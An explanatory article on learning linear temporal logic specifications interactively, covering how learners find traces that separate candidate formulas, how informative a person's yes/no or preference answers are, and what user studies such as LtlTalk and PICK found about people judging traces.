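# When a trace that separates two temporal specifications draws no useful answer from a person

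## How a learner uses separating traces to ask about a temporal rule

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about the order in which things happen. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and engineers now also use it to state what robots and business processes must do over time. For example, an LTL rule can require that every request eventually gets a reply, or that a door stays shut until someone enters a code. These rules are precise enough for a computer to check or plan with, but they are hard to write. Many people who know exactly how a robot should behave could not write the formula.

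A program, called the learner, can find the formula while the person only judges behaviour. The learner keeps every formula that agrees with the person's judgements so far. It picks two that still differ, shows the person a behaviour that one formula accepts and the other rejects, and asks whether that behaviour is acceptable. Either answer rules out at least one formula. But the answer may have nothing to do with which of the two formulas the person means. The person may dislike what either formula allows, or not care about the difference between them. The two formulas may also differ only on a technicality of the logic, or only after the point where the person stops watching.

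### Traces and formulas

Suppose a delivery robot is described by two propositions, or basic statements. The proposition *pickup* is true at a step where the robot picks up an object, and *deliver* is true at a step where it delivers one. A trace is a sequence of steps, each listing the propositions true at that step. For example, {pickup};{deliver} is a pickup followed by a delivery, {pickup, deliver} is a single step at which both happen, and {} is a step at which neither does.

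Pnueli's logic deals with infinite traces, but a person can only watch finite ones, and a robot's training episodes are finite too. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), a study of temporal rules in reinforcement learning, therefore uses the finite version, LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi gave the standard definition of LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators.

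| Operator | Reading | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | a next step exists and φ holds there |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |

A trace satisfies a formula φ if φ holds at the trace's first step. The language of φ, written L(φ), is the set of all traces that satisfy φ.

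The formula G(pickup → F deliver) requires every pickup to have a delivery at the same step or later. It is true on the trace {pickup};{deliver}, because the delivery at the second step satisfies F deliver at the first, and the implication holds at the second step because there is no pickup there. The formula is false on {deliver};{pickup}. The first step passes because it has no pickup, but F deliver fails at the second step because the trace ends there and the earlier delivery doesn't count.

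Under this definition, F includes the present step, so the one-step trace {pickup, deliver} satisfies G(pickup → F deliver), though a person who thinks of delivery as coming *after* a pickup might well reject it. X is always false at the last step because no next step exists.

### The candidates

Suppose the person has accepted {pickup};{deliver} and rejected {pickup, deliver}. A candidate is a formula that accepts the first trace and rejects the second. G(pickup → F deliver) is not a candidate because it accepts both. The candidates include X deliver, G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a delivery at a strictly later step, and G¬(pickup ∧ deliver), which only forbids doing both at once. The two labels are not enough to distinguish these very different rules.

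The same ambiguity arises when a learner infers temporal formulas from a fixed set of labelled traces. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) turned the search for the smallest formula that fits a sample into a series of satisfiability problems (questions of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical expression true). They noted that several formulas with different meanings can tie for smallest and imposed no preference among them.

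More labels help, but *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) shows that for most fragments of the logic, no finite set of labelled finite traces singles out one formula. For example, F deliver and "deliver within the first n steps" agree on every trace of at most n steps. However many traces the person labels, the labels cannot distinguish the two rules if n is at least the length of the longest trace.

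A learner must therefore limit its candidates in order to finish. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) limit both the size of a formula, which is the number of operators and literals (propositions or their negations) it contains, and its depth, which is how deeply its temporal operators nest. For example, G(pickup → F deliver) has size 5 and depth 2. These limits make the number of candidates finite, though there can still be millions.

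### Finding a trace on which two formulas disagree

A separating trace for two candidate formulas φ and ψ is a trace that satisfies exactly one of them. The set of all such traces is the symmetric difference L(φ) △ L(ψ). If this set is empty, the formulas are equivalent, and a learner cannot distinguish them by asking about behaviour.

The standard way to find a separating trace uses automata. A deterministic finite automaton reads a trace step by step, moves among finitely many states, and accepts the trace if it ends in a state designated as accepting. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The learner runs the automata for φ and ψ side by side as one combined machine, whose states are pairs, and designates a pair as accepting when exactly one of its two states is accepting. This product automaton accepts exactly the traces on which the formulas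 disagree, so any path from the start to an accepting pair gives a separating trace. If no such path exists, the formulas are equivalent.

Building both automata in full is often wasted effort. Roy and Huang instead use progression, which rewrites a formula after each step into the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Their small example, with the letters renamed, compares pickup U deliver with F deliver:

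- After an empty step {}, pickup U deliver has failed for good, since the robot has neither delivered nor kept picking up. It progresses to *false*. F deliver progresses to itself.
- After a further step {deliver}, F deliver has become *true*, and *false* is still *false*.

One formula now accepts and the other rejects, so {};{deliver} separates them. The search explores pairs of progressed formulas breadth-first, so the first separating trace it finds is a shortest one. At each pair, it checks whether the two formulas would give different verdicts if the trace stopped there, and it drops any pair whose members have become identical. In the worst case the number of pairs grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formulas. The implementation stops after 100,000 pairs, but it rarely gets near that limit. Before searching, the program scans a pool of up to 5,000 short traces, and most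 comparisons end at that step.

A third method is to give the expression (φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ) to a SAT solver, or to an SMT solver, which also handles arithmetic. For a given trace length, the solver looks for truth values of each proposition at each step that make the expression true, and any solution is a separating trace. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes LtlTalk, a tool that uses this method. Constraints about the robot's world are easy to add to the expression. The drawback is that when the solver finds nothing, the formulas may be equivalent, or the length limit may have been too low.

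All of these methods consider only the formulas, and the trace they return can be odd to ask a person about. On infinite traces, GF deliver (deliveries never stop coming) and FG deliver (from some point on, every step is a delivery) are different rules. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on finite traces both mean that the last step is a delivery. Roy and Huang also allow the empty trace, which has no steps, and the two formulas differ only on that trace. A learner could therefore separate them only by asking a person whether a trace with no steps is acceptable.

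### From a label to a smaller set of candidates

Roy and Huang's procedure combines these pieces. It starts with a few labelled traces and the candidates that fit them, then repeats the following steps.

1. The learner holds one candidate as its hypothesis, at first a smallest one.
2. It picks another candidate as the rival.
3. It looks for a separating trace. If none exists, the rival is equivalent to the hypothesis and the learner drops it without asking anything.
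4. Otherwise it asks for a label on that trace. This is a membership query: is this one trace acceptable?
5. It deletes every candidate that disagrees with the label, including any that had no part in the comparison. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.

In its exhaustive form the loop ends when no remaining candidate can be told apart from the hypothesis.

Roy and Huang illustrate it with the delivery robot. The target, the rule the user has in mind, is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), which requires a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. At one point in the run, the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver) and the rival is the target. The learner shows {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}. This trace satisfies the hypothesis, because both pickups have a delivery later on. It violates the target, because after the first pickup the robot picks up again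 before delivering. No shorter trace would separate the two, since a second pickup between a pickup and its delivery needs three steps. The user rejects the trace, so the rival replaces the hypothesis. The whole run took 16 labels, including the two it started with, after the user had also said in plain language that a delivery should follow a pickup. Without that remark, it took 20.

The loop is guaranteed to end with a formula equivalent to the target if the target is among the candidates, the labels are correct, and the search finds a separating trace whenever one exists. After the initial sample, it needs at most one question fewer than the number of candidates with different meanings. The learner never deletes the target, because the target agrees with every correct label. Each question separates two candidates, so each label deletes at least one.

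In practice the learner does far better than the bound. When it compared all rivals, it found an equivalent of every one of 36 target formulas, in searches of up to 5.1 million formulas. After an initial sample of ten traces, it needed 6.2 more labels on average when any trace was allowed, and 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a simulated environment. An environment makes the task easier partly because some formulas that differ in general agree on every trace that can occur in it. In the Taxi benchmark, this is true of "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually have the passenger aboard, and deliver at that point or later", since a taxi cannot drop off someone it never picked up.

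Half of the proof holds however the person answers. Either label for a separating trace removes a candidate, so the set of candidates would shrink even if the person labeled traces at random. The target is guaranteed to survive only if the labels agree with it. They always did in these experiments because the "user" was a simulated teacher, a program that evaluates the known target on each trace. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users and noisy labels to future work. The results are good evidence that the search is efficient, but they don't show whether a person could answer the questions it produces.

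### Showing separating traces to people

The idea of showing such traces to people who do not read logic goes back to LtlTalk. The user gives the tool one sentence and one demonstration, and then only accepts or rejects the traces it shows. Gavran and colleagues chose this design because users can show a robot how to do a task, but they get confused when asked to show how *not* to do it, and they find LTL formulas hard to inspect.

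In their running example the user tells a robot in a grid world to take one red item from the square (7,4), and steers it there to pick one up. LtlTalk makes its own negative examples from this single demonstration. It assumes that the user would have stopped earlier if stopping earlier had been enough, so every shorter version of the path counts as a failure. It likewise assumes that the user picked up nothing unnecessary. A solver then looks for small formulas that fit, favouring those whose parts overlap with the words of the sentence. Four candidates come out:

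- pick one red item at (7,4);
- pick one item of any colour there;
- pick every red item there;
- pass over a wet tile first, then pick every red item there.

The tool now generates a world in which the only thing at (7,4) is a green triangle, and shows the robot taking it. The user rejects this, which eliminates "one item of any colour". The tool then shows a world with two red items on the square, where the robot stays dry and takes only one of them. The user accepts, which eliminates both candidates that require every red item and leaves only the first reading. LtlTalk varies the starting world as well as the robot's path, and its solver keeps the trace short and the world uncluttered.

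Gavran and colleagues tested LtlTalk on ten tasks with known target formulas, running each task five times. The tool asked 2.4 questions on average. Before any question, the target was the top-ranked candidate in 15 of the 50 runs. After the questions, LtlTalk returned the target in 38 runs, which were all the runs where it was among the five initial candidates. Ten of the twelve failures came from two tasks whose formulas exceeded the size limit. When the target was missing from the candidates, the tool still asked questions (three on average for one of those two tasks) and chose among formulas that were all wrong.

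Earlier in the same year as LtlTalk, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, also had a learner question a person. Their robot performed table-setting routines and asked its teacher whether each was acceptable. The learner holds a probability for every candidate formula and performs the routine whose acceptability is most uncertain under all of them together, rather than setting one formula against another. In one example with two formulas, both forbid placing the fork and require the bowl eventually, and one of them, with probability 0.3, also requires the plate before the bowl. A run in which the robot sets down only the bowl separates the two, and the learner gives it a 0.7 chance of being acceptable. The teacher's label then shifts the probabilities. A formula that disagrees with the label keeps a very small weight, whereas Roy and Huang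 would delete it. The model treats the teacher's assessments as perfect.

### Labelling one trace or comparing two

Roy and Huang, LtlTalk, and Shah and colleagues all ask a person to judge one trace. The other common form is the preference query, in which the person sees two traces and says which is better. Shah and colleagues describe robotics research that uses these queries, beginning with Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, who picked pairs of robot trajectories by how much of the hypothesis space an answer would remove. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies pairwise comparisons to temporal formulas.

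To test φ against ψ with a comparison, the learner would ideally show one trace that only φ accepts beside one that only ψ accepts, but such a pair may not exist. For example, every trace that satisfies the robot's target also satisfies G(pickup → F X deliver), so no trace satisfies only the target. The learner can still show {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} next to {pickup};{deliver}. Only the second trace satisfies the target, but both satisfy the looser formula, which gives no reason to prefer either, so the permitted answers must include "no difference".

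A person who labels a trace also has to judge the trace itself, whereas a preference only ranks it against another. Someone can sensibly prefer {pickup};{pickup};{deliver} to {pickup};{}, where the object never arrives, while wanting neither.

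## When the answer to a separating trace is informative

A search procedure can guarantee that two formulas disagree on a trace, but not that a person's answer will reveal which formula the person means. In the robot example, G(pickup → F X deliver) accepts the trace {pickup};{pickup};{deliver}, and G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) rejects it. When the user rejects this trace, the learner infers that the user means the stricter formula. That inference depends on five premises.

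1. The target is among the candidates. For a question that sets two formulas against each other, the target has to be one of those two. If the person finds both behaviours on offer unacceptable, it is neither, and rejecting what one formula allows gives no support to the other.
2. The answer reports membership in the target. The person should say "acceptable" exactly when the target accepts the trace. Vacuous satisfaction can break this premise: a trace with no pickup satisfies G(pickup → F deliver), but someone who watches the robot do nothing may answer a different question, such as whether it did its job. A forced choice between two unacceptable traces breaks it too, since the person can then only report which is less bad.
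3. The person has an opinion on this trace. This fails when the person does not care about the difference, so that the trace lies in the no-opinion region.
4. The person sees all that matters. This fails when the formulas differ only beyond the horizon, after the last step on display.
5. The person reads the trace correctly.

None of the four failures involves misreading the trace. A person can misread any trace, even one they have a firm opinion about, and researchers have measured how often people make this kind of error.

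### How much an answer is worth

Let A be the answer and C the candidate that matches the target. The entropy H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) measures, in bits, how uncertain the learner is about the answer before asking. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the learner already knows what the person will say. The conditional entropy H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the right candidate. The information in the answer is the difference:

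I(A; C) = H(A) − H(A | C)

It is zero exactly when the answer has the same probabilities under every candidate.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely and the person answers perfectly. Then H(A) = 1 and H(A | C) = 0, so the answer gives 1 bit, which settles the matter. Now suppose that 30% of the answers are coin flips. Half of the flips come out right by luck, so the error rate is 15%. H(A) is still 1, but

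H(A | C) = −0.15 log₂ 0.15 − 0.85 log₂ 0.85 ≈ 0.61

and the answer gives only about 0.39 bit. Flipping a coin on 30% of the questions costs 61% of the information, because the learner can't tell the flips from the real answers. If the person said "no opinion" in those cases instead of flipping, the answers would be worth 0.7 bit on average.

After one such noisy answer, the favoured candidate has a probability of 85%, but a learner that deletes the other candidate treats that probability as 100%.

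Learners often choose their questions by the first term of the formula, H(A), alone. One of the orders that Roy and Huang tested, "split", prefers traces that about half of the remaining candidates accept, so that either label deletes about half of them. If all candidates are equally likely, this maximises H(A). It ignores H(A | C), which is harmless only if the person's answers are perfect. If the person has no view on a trace, their answer gives no information about which candidate is correct, even when the trace splits the candidates exactly in half.

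### Uninformative answers, misleading answers and slips

Both random and predictable answers can be uninformative. A person with no opinion might flip a coin, which gives H(A) = H(A | C) = 1, or say "fine" to everything they don't care about, which gives H(A) = H(A | C) = 0. In both cases H(A) − H(A | C) is zero, so the learner should leave its candidates unchanged.

A misleading answer depends on the target, but not in the way the learner assumes. Suppose the screen lists the steps of a trace with the earliest at the top, but the person assumes the newest is at the top, as in an inbox. One candidate requires a pickup and then a delivery, and the other requires a delivery and then a pickup. The learner shows {pickup};{deliver}. The person reads this as a delivery followed by a pickup, so they reject the trace if they want the pickup first and accept it if they want the delivery first. The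 answer carries a full bit of information, and a learner that modeled the misreading could reverse it. A learner that doesn't model it deletes the correct formula every time. So I(A; C) measures how much a learner could extract with a correct model of how the person answers, not how much the answer harms a learner with a wrong one.

A slip is an error with no pattern, such as a click on the wrong button. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes a mistake, which is any wrong answer, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about the subject. A misconception can cause a wrong answer, but so can tiredness, misunderstanding the question or accidentally ticking the wrong box.

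In principle, a learner can tell slips from the other two by asking again. If the person slips 15% of the time, independently each time, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 6% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a misreading, because the person will misread the trace in the same way again. It doesn't help with a missing opinion either, since the majority of three coin flips is still a coin flip. (A person who remembers the earlier question may also just repeat the earlier answer.)

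### How accurately people judge traces

Greenman and colleagues asked people whether a trace satisfies an LTL formula. Each trace had four states followed by a fifth that repeats forever. The traces described a panel with a red, a green and a blue light or, in the last round, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. The participants were 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students from a later year of the same course, who thought aloud while answering. Together they gave 728 yes/no answers.

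The error counts add up to 82 answers, or 11%, that Greenman and colleagues attribute to a misconception. The rate was 12% for the first group of students, 3% for the researchers and 14% for the students who thought aloud. The until operator accounted for 51 of the 82 errors. In 40 of these, people treated it as if its right side did not have to come true, so *pickup* U *deliver* would allow a robot to keep picking things up and never deliver. In the other 11, they thought the left side had to become false when the right side came true.

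Much of this doesn't apply to a learner's question. Someone who misunderstands "until" will misjudge a trace against a formula that contains it, but a learner never shows the formula. The person only has to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, which doesn't require understanding the operator. Only errors in reading traces matter here, but the 11% also includes errors in reading formulas.

The first of these three rounds gives some evidence about reading traces alone. Its traces were plain text, and the notation did not mark that the last state repeats forever, though the instructions explained this. Greenman and colleagues found identifiable confusion about the notation in thirteen responses from that class of 57, and they suspect that the notation also misled others less visibly. They switched to pictures with arrows in the later rounds. They also warn that small changes to a trace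 might change the responses, which matters for a learner that shows whichever separating trace its search finds first.

Some apparent errors are differences in intention. Greenman and colleagues also had people translate English sentences into LTL, including one with the phrase "Blue will turn on", by which the researchers meant that the light is on now or later. Some participants reasonably wrote a formula in which the light starts off and then comes on. The slides in *Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, draw a similar distinction between two sentences. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't require the robot to leave once the battery is full, but "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then goes off. Someone who understands the motor sentence this way and rejects a trace in which the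 motor keeps running after arrival has read the trace correctly. They mean something stricter than the LTL operator, so scoring their answer against the plain until formula would count a correct answer as wrong.

### A tendency to say yes

The errors may also be more common in one direction. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reanalysed the trace judgements from *Little Tricky Logic* and separated the traces that satisfy their formula from those that violate it. Every group gave significantly more correct answers than wrong ones on the satisfying traces, but at least one group did not on the violating traces. The first class of students also had more trouble with the violating traces.

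Siu and colleagues found a stronger version of this in an experiment. They recruited 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and showed them games of capture the flag on a grid. Each game came with a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with explicit time bounds. The participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game for the blue team. They could answer that the specification is valid, that no plan can satisfy it, or that blue can still lose under some plan that satisfies it. Each participant judged 30 specifications, presented as formulas, English text or decision trees.

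On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text. They were right more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Confidence was little help in spotting errors, because participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right, and the group familiar with formal methods showed no significant difference.

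The 45% comes from a task that required checking every possible plan against a specification. That is much harder than watching one behaviour and judging it, so the figure does not estimate how well people label traces. The bias towards "valid" is more relevant, because a similar pattern shows up in the reanalysed trace data, where the task was to judge a single trace.

A bias towards yes loses less information than coin flips at the same error rate. Suppose a person accepts every acceptable trace but also accepts 30% of the unacceptable ones. With two equally likely candidates, the overall error rate is 15%, as in the coin-flip case, but the answer gives 0.49 bit of information instead of 0.39. This is because a "no" is always correct, while a "yes" raises the probability of the candidate that accepts the trace only to 77%. A learner can use this difference if it accounts for the bias, but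 one that treats both labels alike will keep formulas that are too permissive.

### PICK, a test with people who do not know the logic

The experiment closest to a learner's real question comes from Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. In their tool, PICK, a language model turns a plain English description into several candidate expressions, and the tool then finds examples on which the candidates disagree. It shows the examples two at a time, because research on learning suggests that people notice differences better side by side. The person labels each example separately as "accept", "reject" or "unsure", so they can reject both.

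PICK counts votes instead of deleting a candidate at the first disagreement.

- If the person accepts an example, every candidate that accepts it gets an upvote and every candidate that rejects it gets a downvote.
- If the person rejects an example, the candidates that accept it get a downvote. The others get nothing, so that no formula can win merely because the person disliked everything else.
- "Unsure" changes no votes.
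- Two downvotes remove a candidate. To win, a candidate also needs some upvotes, at least four in the user studies.

The threshold of two came from pilot runs. When a single downvote was enough to eliminate a candidate, a large share of participants eliminated every candidate. With two, that share fell by an average of 27% across problems. These pilots used regular expressions (patterns for matching text), but they show that single labels from real people were too unreliable for Roy and Huang's deletion rule.

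An example is informative in the sense of I(A; C) only if the person's answer depends on which candidate they mean, and no method of constructing examples can ensure that. Prasad and colleagues use the word in a different sense when they write that every example PICK shows is "informative by construction". They mean that each classification counts as a vote for or against at least one remaining candidate. PICK's "unsure" button, which participants did use, suggests that the designers knew a person's answer might not depend on the candidate they mean.

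For the LTL study, Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 crowdworkers with programming experience and some familiarity with Boolean logic, but no assumed knowledge of LTL. The participants went through a tutorial about a panel with three coloured lights and practised on three or four traces with feedback. They then worked on three rules:

- RedOnce: the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first (9 candidates).
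- RedOnOff: the red light is on for zero or more states, then turns off and stays off (7 candidates).
- RedBlue: whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later (3 candidates).

The candidates were formulas that people trained in LTL had written for the same sentences in earlier studies, so the wrong ones were real mistakes by trained people. The crowdworkers only labelled pictures of traces and never saw the formulas.

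The crowdworkers ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts, or 56%. In the two earlier studies, the trained participants wrote a correct formula 43% and 44% of the time. This is encouraging for asking people about traces, but the crowdworkers' task was easier in one respect, because the correct formula was always among the candidates, while the trained participants had to write it themselves.

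The crowdworkers' advantage also comes mainly from one rule, RedOnce. In the published data, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)* (2026), their odds of success on that rule were more than six times those of the trained groups. Their odds were slightly higher on RedOnOff, and about half to two thirds those of the trained groups on RedBlue, the rule with the fewest candidates. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant.

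| Rule | Candidates | Median labels, all participants | Median labels, correct participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedOnce | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| RedOnOff | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| RedBlue | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The *Eventually, Understanding* slides give medians of 13, 10 and 8, which match the paper's figures for all participants. Successful participants needed 16 labels on RedOnOff, so many of the unsuccessful runs must have been short. Finishing quickly on that task often meant that the person had voted out the correct formula.

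If every answer is correct, two separating traces are always enough for three candidates. The median for RedBlue is eight because of the votes that PICK requires to protect against errors.

Prasad and colleagues report accuracy per rule, not per trace, but their voting scheme allows a rough estimate of the error rate per trace. A label that disagrees with the correct formula gives it a downvote, and two downvotes remove it, so everyone who missed the correct formula must have given at least two wrong labels. If errors were independent and each rule took 13 labels, an error rate of about 11% per trace would produce the observed 56% accuracy. At that rate, an answer that separates two equally likely candidates gives about half a bit of information. However, the number of labels varied a lot, and errors probably cluster, since someone who misunderstands a sentence will go wrong on every trace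 where the misunderstanding matters.

### When the correct candidate is missing

PICK's other two studies used regular expressions and access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what with a resource. Each had three groups of 50 people. One group chose from the list of candidates without seeing examples, one labelled examples with the list visible, and one labelled examples without the list.

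| Problem | Choosing from the list | Labelling, list visible | Labelling, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's (regular expression) | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates, no correct candidate | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting (access policy) | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Labelling examples did better than choosing from the list on every problem, though the difference was not always significant. Showing the list alongside the examples made no significant difference.

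In the dates problem, Prasad and colleagues deliberately left the correct target expression out of the candidates, so the right response was to eliminate all of them. About two thirds of the people who labelled examples did so, compared with 26% of those who only saw the list of candidates. Individual labels can therefore expose a missing target, provided that the tool lets people reject every candidate and treats an empty list as a result.

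An empty list is ambiguous, though, because either a missing target or two mistakes by the person can produce it. In the access-control study, the correct policy was always available, yet people who labelled examples were two to four times as likely to eliminate all the candidates as people who chose from the list. Prasad and colleagues still prefer no result to a wrong one, since a person who ends up with nothing at least knows that something went wrong.

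### What simulated teachers leave out

Most learners of temporal rules have never been tested with a person. Roy and Huang's simulated teacher has a target formula, so it can answer for every trace, including the empty one. It evaluates the whole trace without error. The learner also searches all formulas up to one size larger than the target, so the target is always a candidate.

H(A | C) is zero for every trace by definition, so every answer provides the full H(A) of information, and any trace that separates two live candidates is informative. Such an experiment can't produce a case in which the formulas differ but the answer carries no information, however many runs it includes.

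In one experiment, Roy and Huang gave their learner false hints about the target and let it use them to restrict the search, which could exclude the target. The labels were still perfect, but the number of successful runs on unrestricted traces fell from 100 out of 100 to 74 or 58, depending on the type of hint. An experimenter could similarly simulate a teacher with no opinion on a chosen set of traces to show how missing opinions affect a learner. The experimenter would still have to assume how often real people lack an opinion, and on which traces.

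The same limit applies outside temporal logic. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, 2026) translate English statements about Java code into formal assertions. When two plausible translations remain, their tool Monty finds a concrete case on which the translations differ and asks the programmer about it. In the experiments, a program given the correct assertion answers in the programmer's place.

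Their main example is a sentence saying that when an element is inserted into a list at a valid index, the value at that index afterwards is the inserted element. Two translations survive, and they differ only when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object". The simulated programmer has an answer because the reference assertion covers null. A real programmer who wrote that sentence may never have thought about null. They might work out an answer on the spot, pick one just to move on, or say that it doesn't matter. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because its programmer can always consult the reference assertion.

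Studies with people don't automatically solve this problem. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claim people can interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. PICK tested people but gave them the rule. The instructions for the regular-expression study asked participants to follow the stated specification rather than their own intuitive interpretation, and Prasad and colleagues chose not to study poorly worded descriptions. Giving participants the rule allows their answers to be scored and is a reasonable way to find out whether people can read traces. But it also means the participants were applying someone else's formula, much as a simulated teacher does, though with errors. Measuring how often people have no opinion would require participants who bring their own rule, and there would then be no answer key to score them against.

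## Pairs of traces that are both unacceptable

When neither of two candidate formulas, A and B, is a stricter version of the other, the learner can find one trace that only A accepts and another that only B accepts. It can then show the person both traces and ask which one they want. If they want one of them, that choice points to one formula. But if the target formula rejects both traces, it differs from both A and B, so no answer can pick out the right formula from those two.

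Suppose a user wants a robot to visit room 2 without hitting anything. With the propositions *room1*, *room2* and *collide*, the target is F room2 ∧ G¬collide. The learner has two candidates left, F room1 and F room2, and finds these traces:

- the room-1 trace, {collide};{room1}
- the room-2 trace, {collide};{collide};{room2}

The user rejects both traces because of the collisions. Neither candidate includes a condition on collisions, so the search does not rule them out. If a solver set *collide* by a coin flip at every step, both traces in a two-step pair would contain a collision 56% of the time.

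A target like this one can easily be missing from the candidates. F room2 has size 2, while F room2 ∧ G¬collide has size 5, and each further prohibition adds three. A learner with a size limit of 4 can express where the robot should go, but not that it must avoid crashing on the way.

### Three ways to ask about the pair

If the user labels each trace separately, they reject both. The first rejection deletes F room1, the second deletes F room2, and the learner has no candidates left. It now knows that something is wrong with its set of formulas. (PICK, which needs two downvotes to remove a candidate, would need a second pair like this one.)

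If the user must instead say which trace is better, they pick the room-1 trace because it has one collision and the other has two. The learner then keeps F room1 and deletes F room2, even though F room2 was at least right about the room.

The learner could also show a single trace. The user would reject it whichever room they wanted, so the answer carries no information about the room. Rejecting the room-1 trace deletes F room1, and rejecting the room-2 trace deletes F room2, so the learner's choice of trace decides which formula survives.

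PICK has a partial safeguard against this. According to Prasad and colleagues, if only one candidate remains and it has too few upvotes, PICK keeps asking the user about traces, and where possible it shows one that the candidate accepts and one that it rejects. F room1 would fail this check because the user would not accept a robot that only visits room 1. F room2 could still pass if the later traces happened to contain no collisions.

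A forced choice between two bad traces can still be useful. If both traces had exactly one collision, the user would probably prefer the robot that reached room 2, and the learner would be right to favour F room2 over F room1. The answer would be informative about the room because both traces would have the same flaw. It would give the learner no information about that flaw, though, and the surviving formula would still permit collisions.

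### Membership-respecting preferences

Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, cite earlier research in which people preferred comparing to labelling and made fewer mistakes when comparing, both good reasons to ask for comparisons. (This is not the group behind the table-setting robot.) To learn a formula from comparisons, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues need a link between "better" and "acceptable".

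Write x ≼ y for "y is at least as good as x", and let φ(x) be 1 if φ accepts x and 0 if it rejects x. A person's preferences are membership-respecting for φ if

x ≼ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y)

The condition requires the person to rank every accepted trace above every rejected one, but it doesn't restrict how they rank two rejected traces or two accepted ones.

The learner assumes that the person's preferences respect the target, and it deletes every candidate for which an answer breaks the condition. Let *a* be the trace that only A accepts and *b* the trace that only B accepts. If the person says that *a* is better, then b ≼ a, so φ(b) ≤ φ(a) must hold. For A this reads 0 ≤ 1, which is true. For B it reads 1 ≤ 0, which is false, so the learner deletes B. For a target that rejects both traces it reads 0 ≤ 0, which is true. The other answers work the same way:

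| Answer | What must hold | A | B | Target, if it is a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is better | φ(b) ≤ φ(a) | kept | deleted | kept |
| *b* is better | φ(a) ≤ φ(b) | deleted | kept | kept |
| equally good | φ(a) = φ(b) | deleted | deleted | kept |
| incomparable | nothing | kept | kept | kept |

The last column shows why the condition can't prevent the problem in the robot example. Every answer is consistent with the target, so a user can honestly pick the room-1 trace without violating the condition. Shah and colleagues note that for such a pair, any answer except "incomparable" distinguishes the two formulas. That is true here too, but a strict preference only distinguishes between two wrong formulas.

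"Equally good" works well on this pair because it deletes both wrong candidates, but it works badly when one candidate is stricter than the other. Suppose the candidates are F room1 and F(room1 ∨ room2), which accepts a visit to either room, and the learner shows {collide};{room1} and {collide};{room2}. The user finds them equally bad. F room1 accepts only the first trace, so the learner deletes it. F(room1 ∨ room2) accepts both, which satisfies φ(a) = φ(b), so the learner keeps it even though the user considers both traces bad. A learner that offers "equal" therefore also needs to distinguish equally good traces from equally bad ones.

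In experiments by Shah and colleagues on the Tomita languages, seven small automata that serve as a standard benchmark, one of the simulated teachers could rank two rejected strings. It preferred the string that took longer to reach a state from which the automaton can never accept. If neither string reached such a state, it preferred the one with the longer acceptable beginning. This ranking always comes from the target's own automaton, whereas a person's ranking may depend on something else, such as how hard the robot hit the wall.

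The results also show that it may take many comparisons to save one label. As the penalty for a label rose from one to eight times the penalty for a comparison, the learner used fewer labels and more comparisons. On the fifth language, the average number of labels fell from 8.4 to 4.2 while comparisons rose from 5.1 to 9.1, about one extra comparison for each label saved. On the seventh, labels fell from 17.3 to 12.2 while comparisons rose from 11.5 to 78.7, about thirteen for each label saved.

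### When choosing the lesser evil does no harm

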